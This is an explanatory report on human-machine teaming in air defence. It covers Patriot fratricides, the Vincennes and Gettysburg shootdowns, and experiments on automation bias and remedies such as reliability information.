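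The first change came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This removed most of the risk to friendly pilots but created a risk of failing to intercept ballistic missiles, which may arrive before the approval does. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot faced no more ballistic missiles, so the new rule was never tested. The Air Force still held authority over firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

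The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended a live check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Together, these measures would have alerted the Tornado's crew that their IFF was not working. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

Hawley's study, which reported in October 2004, made two main proposals:

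- The Army should redesign the operators' role so that soldiers make the firing decision and do not simply accept the computer's recommendation.
- It should build more expert crews and command teams. This meant longer, hands-on training with hard cases, in which the machine is sometimes wrong and the trainees have to find out.

The Defense Science Board similarly called for exercises containing "unbriefed surprises". Crews that have seen only correct labels have no practice in doubting them.

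The Army adopted part of this. It accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions before a shot, and taught trainees to question the computer's classification. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. In later tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. These are Hawley's observations up to 2017, and the Army may have changed more since.

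Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job. He would keep automatic fire, which may be the only defence against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, but limit it to situations that call for it and let crews learn from experience where they can trust the system.

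### Patriot and Aegis

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*, contrasted Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, Aegis officers use automation to carry out the captain's intentions. They choose the rules in advance, know which ones are active and keep control of when the ship may fire. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to leave much of that judgement to the machine.

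Hawley's evidence supports the Patriot half of this contrast. He also compares Patriot units with high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which keep looking for small errors before they grow. He says Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 or in 2017. He does not list Aegis ships among his examples, so the comparison does not show that they meet it.

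The better results aboard Aegis ships could come as much from staffing and equipment as from culture. An Aegis captain has a large team in the ship's combat centre and spends months at sea with the same people. A Patriot control station has a handful of soldiers, and the battery that shot down the Tornado did not have its own data link.

It is not clear that Aegis has had better results than Patriot. Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a US Navy jet in 2024, so people can still approve a shot at the wrong aircraft even when automatic fire is carefully controlled. Counting such disasters can't show which system is better either, just as 2 of 11 is not an error rate per aircraft. A fair comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft each system tracked and the number of real attackers each let through, and neither service has published those figures.

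## Why did the crews of USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg fire on the wrong aircraft?

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On the night of 21–22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one. The Vincennes had accurate data on the airliner, but the crew misreported it. On the Gettysburg the identification equipment was failing, but the console operators thought it was working.

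### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

When the airliner took off, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, some of which had fired on its helicopter that morning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and from testimony. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two commanders senior to him added their own conclusions. Times below are in UTC and distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

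| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | The Airbus leaves Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detects it 47 miles away, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | An operator reports an IFF code that the ship associates with Iranian F-14 fighters. One of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | The ship tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching and that it intends to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
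| 06:52 | The aircraft comes within 20 miles. Captain Will Rogers holds fire, because the ship has detected no fighter radar |
| 06:53 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship |

Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to keep a working gun pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks targets and controls the weapons.

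The Vincennes crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas the week before, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. After the attack on USS Stark in 1987, new rules had told captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Recent encounters also suggested a military aircraft. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the area had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But ships mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures are a poor guide to overall air traffic. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through one regional control centre in one week that July.

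The airliner answered none of the radio warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency, and Navy briefings had told ships not to expect airliners to reply on it. Four went out on the civil distress frequency, but the inquiry found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

### A climb reported as a descent

The tapes show a steady climb from take-off to the moment of impact, at 13,500 feet. Several of the crew remembered a descent.

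| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, the highest point before a descent |
| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | Already descending |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (one operator); 7,800 feet at 450 knots (another) |
| 12 miles | 12,370 feet, at 380 knots | Someone had said that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
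| Around firing | Above 12,000 feet, at about 380 knots | 7,800 feet at 445 knots, and descending |

Between 25 and 12 miles, the airliner gained about 300 feet per mile. The tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed track data to the officers in charge, reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile.

The Vincennes crew had the right altitudes for most of the flight. Operators read out 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet in their radio warnings, and these figures match the tapes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. By his account, the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The internal voice circuit that carried many of these reports is not on the list of circuits the ship taped, so what is known about their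 timing comes largely from memory.

Three other operators supported the coordinator, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the same conclusion independently. The operator who remembered hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet had no altitude readout on his console. The operators' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, as with the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

### An IFF code from somewhere else

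The airliner's transponder sent the same civil code, 6760 in Mode 3, for the whole flight. Aegis attached that code, and never a military one, to the airliner's track. But the operator responsible for identification also used a separate panel, which showed IFF replies without necessarily linking them to a track. On that panel he saw the code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code.

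The probable explanation lies in how the panel worked:

1. The operator chose an area from which the panel would accept replies, and set it over Bandar Abbas as the aircraft took off.
2. The airliner flew on, but the chosen area stayed where it was until someone moved it by hand.
3. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship's question.
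4. The operator took that answer for the airliner's.

When he reported the code, the airliner was about 34 miles from the ship and the airport was about 47 miles from it. If the panel was still set on the airport, it was picking up signals from about 13 miles behind the aircraft. The investigators considered this plausible but could not verify where the reply came from.

The operator had also looked for the aircraft in an airline timetable, which listed flight 655 at 06:20. The aircraft he was tracking had taken off at 06:47.

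Crowe did not think the false code was a critical error, because an attacker might send a civil code or none, and without the false code the track would still have been "assumed enemy". This is right about the ship's orders but underrates the code's effect on the crew. Every aircraft from Iran was "assumed enemy" by default, so "F-14" sounded like new information about this one.

### What happened to track 4474

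The airliner's track number changed early in its flight. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131. The computer on the Vincennes correctly identified the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted 4131 and signalled the other ships to drop 4474.

About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east. Anyone aboard the Vincennes who still used the number 4474 to look up the airliner would have received the strike aircraft's speed and altitude.

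This has become a popular explanation for the imaginary descent, and one detail in the inquiry supports it. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. The reconstruction shows one operator, at a fire-control console, calling up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The coordinator who insisted that the aircraft was descending remembered the change of number, so he at least had noticed it. But Navy analysts could not recover what Rogers and the officers beside him had called up on their consoles, because that part of Aegis left no usable data. One of them could therefore have looked at the wrong aircraft.

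The remembered altitude of 7,800 feet may have a simpler explanation. An aircraft that descended 1,000 feet per mile from 11,000 feet at 15 miles would be at 8,000 feet by 12 miles. Operators who heard the coordinator's reports could have derived a number from them and later believed they had read it. The tapes don't prove this explanation either, but it requires only one person to have been wrong at first.

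### Stress or the display?

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, attributed the coordinator's reports to stress, fatigue and the tension of combat. Witnesses said the coordinator was yelling toward the end. The Navy had sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to advise the inquiry. They suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story fails to take in data that contradict it. The coordinator had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking, and an F-14 attacking a ship might well dive.

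Crowe said that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its data were accurate. He also recommended changing its displays, after he and the Secretary of Defense had watched a partial reconstruction on a replica of the ship's equipment. His recommendations and the inquiry's description of the screens make up most of the case against the design:

- Four large screens gave Rogers and his senior officers their main picture. They showed each track's identity, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude.
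- A crew member had attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on these screens.
- The screen in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was between 3 and 4 miles from the centre, which Rogers considered unusual for an airliner.
- Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles, along with about a dozen other items, and not every console had it. It was a bare number, with nothing to say whether it was rising or falling.

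A single altitude reading of 11,230 feet does not show whether an aircraft is climbing or diving. To tell which, an operator had to remember the previous reading or wait for the next one during a gunfight. The large screens displayed the crew's mistaken conclusion but not the measurement that would have contradicted it.

The crew also had trouble with the controls. The air-defence coordinator pressed "engage" four times before he had chosen a weapon, and each time the system prompted him to select one. Another operator requested a guidance radar for the missiles more than 20 times without success, because his superiors had not completed the authorisation. These problems could reflect stress or a poor interface. The coordinator was also inexperienced, because Rogers had moved his best officer for the job to the seat beside his own.

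That officer was the adviser Rogers relied on. He passed on the reports of a descent as fact, although the console directly in front of him would have shown the altitude rising. He later said that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who made the reports.

Stress and expectation are a better explanation than the display for why the coordinator reported the opposite of what his own console showed. But the display's design helps explain why nobody corrected him. If the large screens had shown "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol, several people could have noticed the contradiction without looking away from the battle.

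It is uncertain whether that would have saved the airliner, and the two commanders disagreed. Crist thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one item was unlikely to have settled the matter, because Rogers still faced an aircraft that came from a military airfield during a gunfight, flew straight at him and answered no warnings. When the missiles hit, the airliner was about 75 seconds from the ship at its final speed. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because Iranian fighters carried missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

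The captain of the Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, and some of his crew identified it as an airliner. The comparison with the Vincennes is only partial, because the Sides was not fighting the boats and the aircraft was going to pass it at a distance. On the Vincennes, one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning had no further effect. Later Navy research found that crews who were not under fire also tended to fit conflicting data into a first guess.

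### Two missiles from the Gettysburg

The Navy released its report on the Gettysburg on 4 December 2025, along with three others on the troubled deployment of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times quote it at length, and together they give this sequence:

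1. On 21 December 2024 the Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crews expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defence. The Gettysburg's captain, who was surprised by the change, called his superiors to express concern.
2. The aircraft began to return. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all of them had landed, but several were still in the air, and two carried the tag "unknown" on the ship's displays.
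3. At about 23:25 UTC the Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was approaching the carrier. The two aircrew first thought it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and both survived.
4. About a minute later the ship fired at a second F/A-18. The pilot accelerated and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burnt out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.
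5. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Some of the confusion is understandable, because a jet coming in to land on a carrier descends towards the ship that the cruiser is protecting. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made it worse, because it implied that any unknown track heading for the carrier was an enemy.

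Press accounts differ on when the shots were fired. Marine Corps Times puts them at 23:25 to 23:26 UTC, about 2:25 a.m. in Yemen, while TWZ says the first crew was watching the missile shortly before 2 a.m. local time. The UTC figure is probably closer to the report's own timeline, since it is precise to the minute. Marine Corps Times also says the Truman had been in the Red Sea for ten days, but its other dates imply seven. Janes and TWZ say about a week.

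### Signals that the crew thought it had

The Gettysburg's two main means of recognising a friendly jet, IFF and the Link 16 data link, had both been unreliable for weeks.

The investigators listed four kinds of IFF fault, which came and went:

| Fault in the report | Probable meaning for an operator |
|---|---|
| "Stale IFF video" | Old replies stay on the screen |
| Mode 5 not displayed | The strongest evidence of a friend is missing |
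| IFF not correlating with CEC, the network that combines radar data from several ships | A reply arrives but does not attach to the shared track |
| "Spiral tracks" | False tracks appear that match no real aircraft |

Link 16 had also become "noticeably degraded". On the evening of the strike it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., and the investigators found a problem with the messages in which aircraft report their positions.

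The ship's radar could provide only part of the missing information. The crew had to reduce its coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing on the Gettysburg. An E-2D radar aircraft from the carrier was overhead but had radar problems. The crew may therefore have had little time to watch the jets' flight paths, though the published accounts do not say how long the crew had tracked each jet.

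The people on watch did not know that IFF was not working. Marine Corps Times quotes the investigators on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were functioning. This was a silent failure like those described earlier, and it was intermittent, which made it especially hard to notice. If IFF had not worked for weeks, operators would have stopped relying on it. Because it often worked, the lack of a reply from these jets seemed to be a sign that they were not friendly.

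The crew could have learned of the faults from one another. Several watchstanders told investigators about frequent IFF problems, but nobody properly reported them up the chain of command, and the strike group had left them essentially unaddressed. Those who knew about the problems were evidently not always the ones deciding what a missing reply meant.

The Gettysburg's crew also did not know the carrier's aircraft well. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. It was in charge of the group's air defence, but its crew had taken no part in planning that day's attack. The carrier air wing's air-defence plan had not been fully approved and had not reached every unit.

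### Almost five minutes without a ceasefire order

At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the Gettysburg might be firing on friendly aircraft, and some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The battle watch captain, who ran the strike group's watch, gave no order to break off or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

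Most of that delay made no difference to the two jets, because both missiles were in the air within about a minute. To protect the second jet, somebody had to stop the launch in that first minute or, if the equipment allowed it, have the missile destroyed in flight. The missing order left any other aircraft still in the air at risk. The second jet survived through its pilot's reaction or luck, without help from anyone on the ships.

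According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also concluded that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

### Two captains judged by different standards

Crowe and Crist both cleared Rogers. Crist wrote that Rogers had made the correct decision given the facts and the short time available to him. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes and placed the main responsibility on Iran, which had started the gun battle and let an airliner fly into it. The inquiry recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

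The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, fared worse. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to both Task & Purpose and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. But they held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew.

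Rogers was cleared although his ship held accurate data, and Hodges was blamed although his identification equipment was failing, largely because the investigators applied different standards. In 1988 the reviewers judged Rogers by what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him, including warnings about his equipment from weeks earlier. Rogers would have been harder to clear by that standard, because the true altitude was on the console beside him. Hodges might have looked better by the 1988 standard, but that depends on exactly what his crew told him before each shot, which the published accounts do not give.

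*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that Hodges had finished his tour when he handed over the ship at a ceremony at sea in January 2025. Some press reports say he was "relieved", but the Navy uses that word for routine handovers as well as dismissals, so his departure does not show that the Navy punished him.

Hodges shared the fault with Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa. Wikoff wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of practice.

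### Why one remedy would not fit both ships

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Real aircraft | Airliner, climbing | F/A-18s returning to their carrier |
| Mistaken for | F-14, descending to attack | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Data aboard the ship | Altitude and civil IFF code correct | Identification data missing, old or attached to nothing |
| Main false belief | The aircraft is diving | IFF and Link 16 are working |
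| Warning that had no effect in time | "Possible COMAIR" | "Stop shooting at us" |
| Display that might have helped | Climb or descent beside the track | Time of the last confirmed IFF test |

An arrow for climb or descent could have exposed the mistake on the Vincennes, but it might have made things worse on the Gettysburg, because jets coming in to land really were descending. A warning that IFF was unreliable could have made the Gettysburg's crew wait or call the carrier. It would have helped little on the Vincennes, where IFF was working and the operator had probably read a reply from the wrong place. He needed a panel that showed where each reply came from.

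More caution would also have carried different risks in the two cases. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an attacking F-14, waiting another minute might have let it release its weapons. The Gettysburg faced a real threat from Houthi missiles and was responsible for protecting the carrier. But if the investigators were right that the strike group had enough time, it could have checked these tracks without leaving the carrier undefended.

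### What the Navy changed

The Secretary of Defense approved the 1988 report and sent it to the Secretary of the Navy for action. The main recommendations concerned the display and the crew:

- The large screens should show whether a track is ascending or descending, and should separate vital data from the rest.
- A senior air-defence officer should confirm important reports, especially any that arrive just before the captain fires.
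- The air-defence coordinator should have a stronger role, and the captain's adviser should not also have to work the radio.
- The Navy should consider testing how crews perform under stress as part of its battle simulations.

Crist also ordered a correction to the standing orders under which every track from Iran began as "unknown, assumed enemy". But a recommendation in 1988 does not prove that a particular change reached the screens of every Aegis ship.

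After the Gettysburg shootdown, Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ, that the service had spent more than $55 million on fixing faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. They said the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The software work was still under way in December 2025. Aircrew had complained earlier that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat, which investigators said was why details of the shootdown had leaked on to social media.

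The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Someone who read only the summary would take the shootdown for a failure of teamwork, although the investigators described weeks of faulty equipment and the Navy spent millions on repairs.

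The released report runs to 152 pages, but the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. The published accounts also lack a second-by-second record of each jet's speed, altitude and IFF replies alongside what the crew said, the kind of data that made the Vincennes inquiry so useful. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether an operator overlooked a friendly signal or the display never showed one. The Navy has not published any test of whether a crew with the corrected software would notice if its IFF stopped working.

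## Do operators catch a wrong machine label, and what helps them?

Patriot crews accepted wrong labels in 2003, and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data in 1988. Accident reports can't show how common either mistake is, because they leave out the times when someone noticed the error and nothing happened. Experiments can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss, but they are much less realistic.

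### Why people follow a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output, for example by firing at a jet labelled as a missile. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An error of commission can also let an attacker through, if the operator accepts a wrong "friend" label.

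The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine performs better. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, saying the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the airliner. The Navy's inquiry supports them only in part. Aegis had the correct altitude and civil code, but the track was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy", so the crew had no "airliner" label to reject.

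A third problem is that people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 labels are correct and an operator handles 50 labels a shift. A wrong label then turns up about once in 20 shifts, and checking all the others seems like wasted effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

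Deferring to such a machine is often reasonable. Suppose the same operator judges tracks correctly 90 per cent of the time, there are only two possible labels, and the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. They can disagree in two ways:

- The operator is right and the machine is wrong: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- The machine is right and the operator is wrong: 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999

The operator is right in fewer than 1 per cent of these disagreements. But if the label is right only half the time, like the "missile" label in the earlier example with few missiles, the same operator is right in 90 per cent of them. A good operator should therefore defer to the machine in the first case and overrule it in the second, but the label looks the same in both.

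### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

1. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
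2. In ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden.
3. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.
4. They could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. As they expected, when the advice came from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those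 with the most background.

Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people changed their answers on the AI's advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. The harder rounds raised the rate of changing answers by three to four percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two.

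Changing an answer does not necessarily show bias, because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong. The fall to 16 per cent could mean better judgement or more aversion, but one result supports better judgement. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. However, few participants were experts, and only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly.

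The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, so these results are weak evidence about operators who can recognise the aircraft.

### Were the cadets more biased?

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a little course credit. For comparison, they used 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

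Soldiers might be more prone to automation bias because they are under pressure to decide quickly, or less prone because of their training. The cadets were less biased. The table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the picture against a guide.

| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
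| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The third row is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets.

Even those rates probably understate how often wrong advice misled people, because it could mislead only someone whose first answer was right. During practice, the public got 52 per cent right and the cadets 77 per cent. If each group's first answers were still that accurate, the public gave in to wrong advice in about a third of the rounds where it could mislead them, and the cadets in about a tenth.

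The last row is hard to interpret. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, or roughly 258 for the cadets, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. But most cadets' first answers were probably right, in which case the correct advice matched what they had already chosen. The count therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that either group rejects good advice nearly half the time.

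Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the cadets' better results but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and did better in practice, yet neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar, and they may have taken it more seriously.

The description of the adviser also affected how often the cadets changed their answers. They did so in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its tables give higher overall rates for both groups without explaining the difference.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-founded trust. In this experiment, however, the description was no guide to accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were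 right only half the time.

The test could not detect errors of omission, because no participant had the chance to notice something that the machine had missed.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger effects in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, which reports two experiments presented as drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with the participant's answer in half of the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The participant could then change the answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

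Participants completed 12 rounds and never learned whether they had been right. The introduction showed pictures of civilians, including children, to make participants take the task seriously.

| | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
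| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice hurts anyone who does better than chance. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers and *r* the share of answers that people change, and if they change right and wrong answers equally often:

accuracy after disagreement = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *r*

The formula gives 46 per cent for the students, but they scored 54 because they were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. For the online group it gives 45 per cent, slightly above the actual figure, perhaps because the robot happened to disagree in harder rounds. Accuracy changed almost not at all when the robot agreed, so the loss over all rounds was about half the loss in rounds where it disagreed. Overall accuracy fell from 72 to roughly 63 per cent for the students and from 65 to roughly 53 per cent for the online group.

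The robot's appearance made little difference. The students followed a robot in the room and one on a screen about equally often. Online, a plain machine that answered in a text box changed people's minds in 65 per cent of disagreements, compared with 68 or 69 per cent for the more talkative versions. Participants' self-doubt mattered more. Students who gave in had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm.

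Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Weapon operators who behaved this way would correct a wrong "hostile" label more readily than a wrong "friend" label, which favours misses over false alarms. A crew that believes a missile is coming at it might well do the opposite.

Holbrook and colleagues call the results overtrust, which is only partly fair. Participants could not check the answer because the symbols had vanished, and the robot said it was programmed to process such images, so an unsure person might sensibly follow it. The robot did say that it could be wrong. Another clue was that it disagreed with the students in 50 per cent of rounds, while a perfect robot would have disagreed in about 28 per cent. But that is a difference of only two or three rounds in 12, too few for most people to notice.

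### How far do these results apply to trained crews?

The participants were not experienced weapon operators, and nobody was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedures. Participants also had unlimited time to answer, so the experiments don't test decisions made in seconds.

Training could change the results in either direction. An operator who knows how a returning jet behaves has better grounds for doubting a "missile" label than a student trying to remember a symbol. But the Army taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system, and that training could make experienced operators easier to mislead.

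Operators might rely more on automation in more dangerous situations. Pearson et al. (2016) describe an earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which 40 people relied more on automation when the scenario was riskier. However, the risk was simulated, and Pearson et al. have doubts about the experiment's methods.

The kind of decision also matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a November 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often questioned a robot's judgement, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot's advice blindly. But people may not notice their own automation bias, and someone who distrusts a machine's ethics may still believe how it labels an aircraft.

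The biggest limitation of all these experiments is that the machine's advice was no better than chance, so they can't show what happens when an operator who has seen thousands of correct labels meets a wrong one. They do show that people follow wrong advice more when they are unsure and cannot check it, and the Patriot crews largely could not check theirs. But the experiments give no usable estimate of how often a Patriot or Aegis crew would follow wrong advice.

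### Which remedies have been tested?

Most of the evidence on remedies is more than ten years old. "Time pressure" in the table means a deadline of seconds, as in air defence.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested under time pressure? | Possible effect on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users how reliable the aid is | Simulated combat identification | Only with general descriptions, in the aircraft tests | More, if a low figure makes the crew hold fire |
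| Show confidence for each label | A laboratory detection task | Not clear | More, if low confidence makes the crew hold fire |
| Give reasons for a threat score | Interviews and studies of how officers judge threats | No | Unknown |
| Force an independent check | An experiment on planning meals | No | More, because the check takes time |
| Practise with injected faults | A process-control simulation | No | More, if crews become too doubtful |
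| Add a second crew member | A simulated flight task | No | More, if both must approve a shot |

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) simulated a rifle-mounted aid that works much like IFF. The aid identifies a soldier as a friend if it receives a reply and as "unknown" if it doesn't. The 24 participants used the aid at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was.

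The experiment measured reliance through response bias, which is how much evidence a person needs before calling a target hostile. If *p* is the chance that an "unknown" target is hostile, the ideal rule is to call it hostile when:

(how well the view fits an enemy ÷ how well it fits a friend) > ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

Suppose 80 per cent of "unknown" targets are hostile and both errors are equally bad. The threshold for judging a target hostile is then 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If a soldier sees a blurred figure that fits a friend three times as well as an enemy, the enemy-to-friend likelihood ratio is 0.33, so "hostile" is still the better guess. If only 67 per cent of "unknown" targets are hostile, the threshold rises to about 0.5, and the soldier should treat the same figure as a friend. If shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing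 an enemy, the threshold in the 80 per cent case becomes 1.25, and the soldier should hold fire.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately than those who did not. How much participants relied on the aid was linked to their trust in it, but not directly to their belief about its reliability. A reliability figure may therefore have little effect if users read it but don't trust it.

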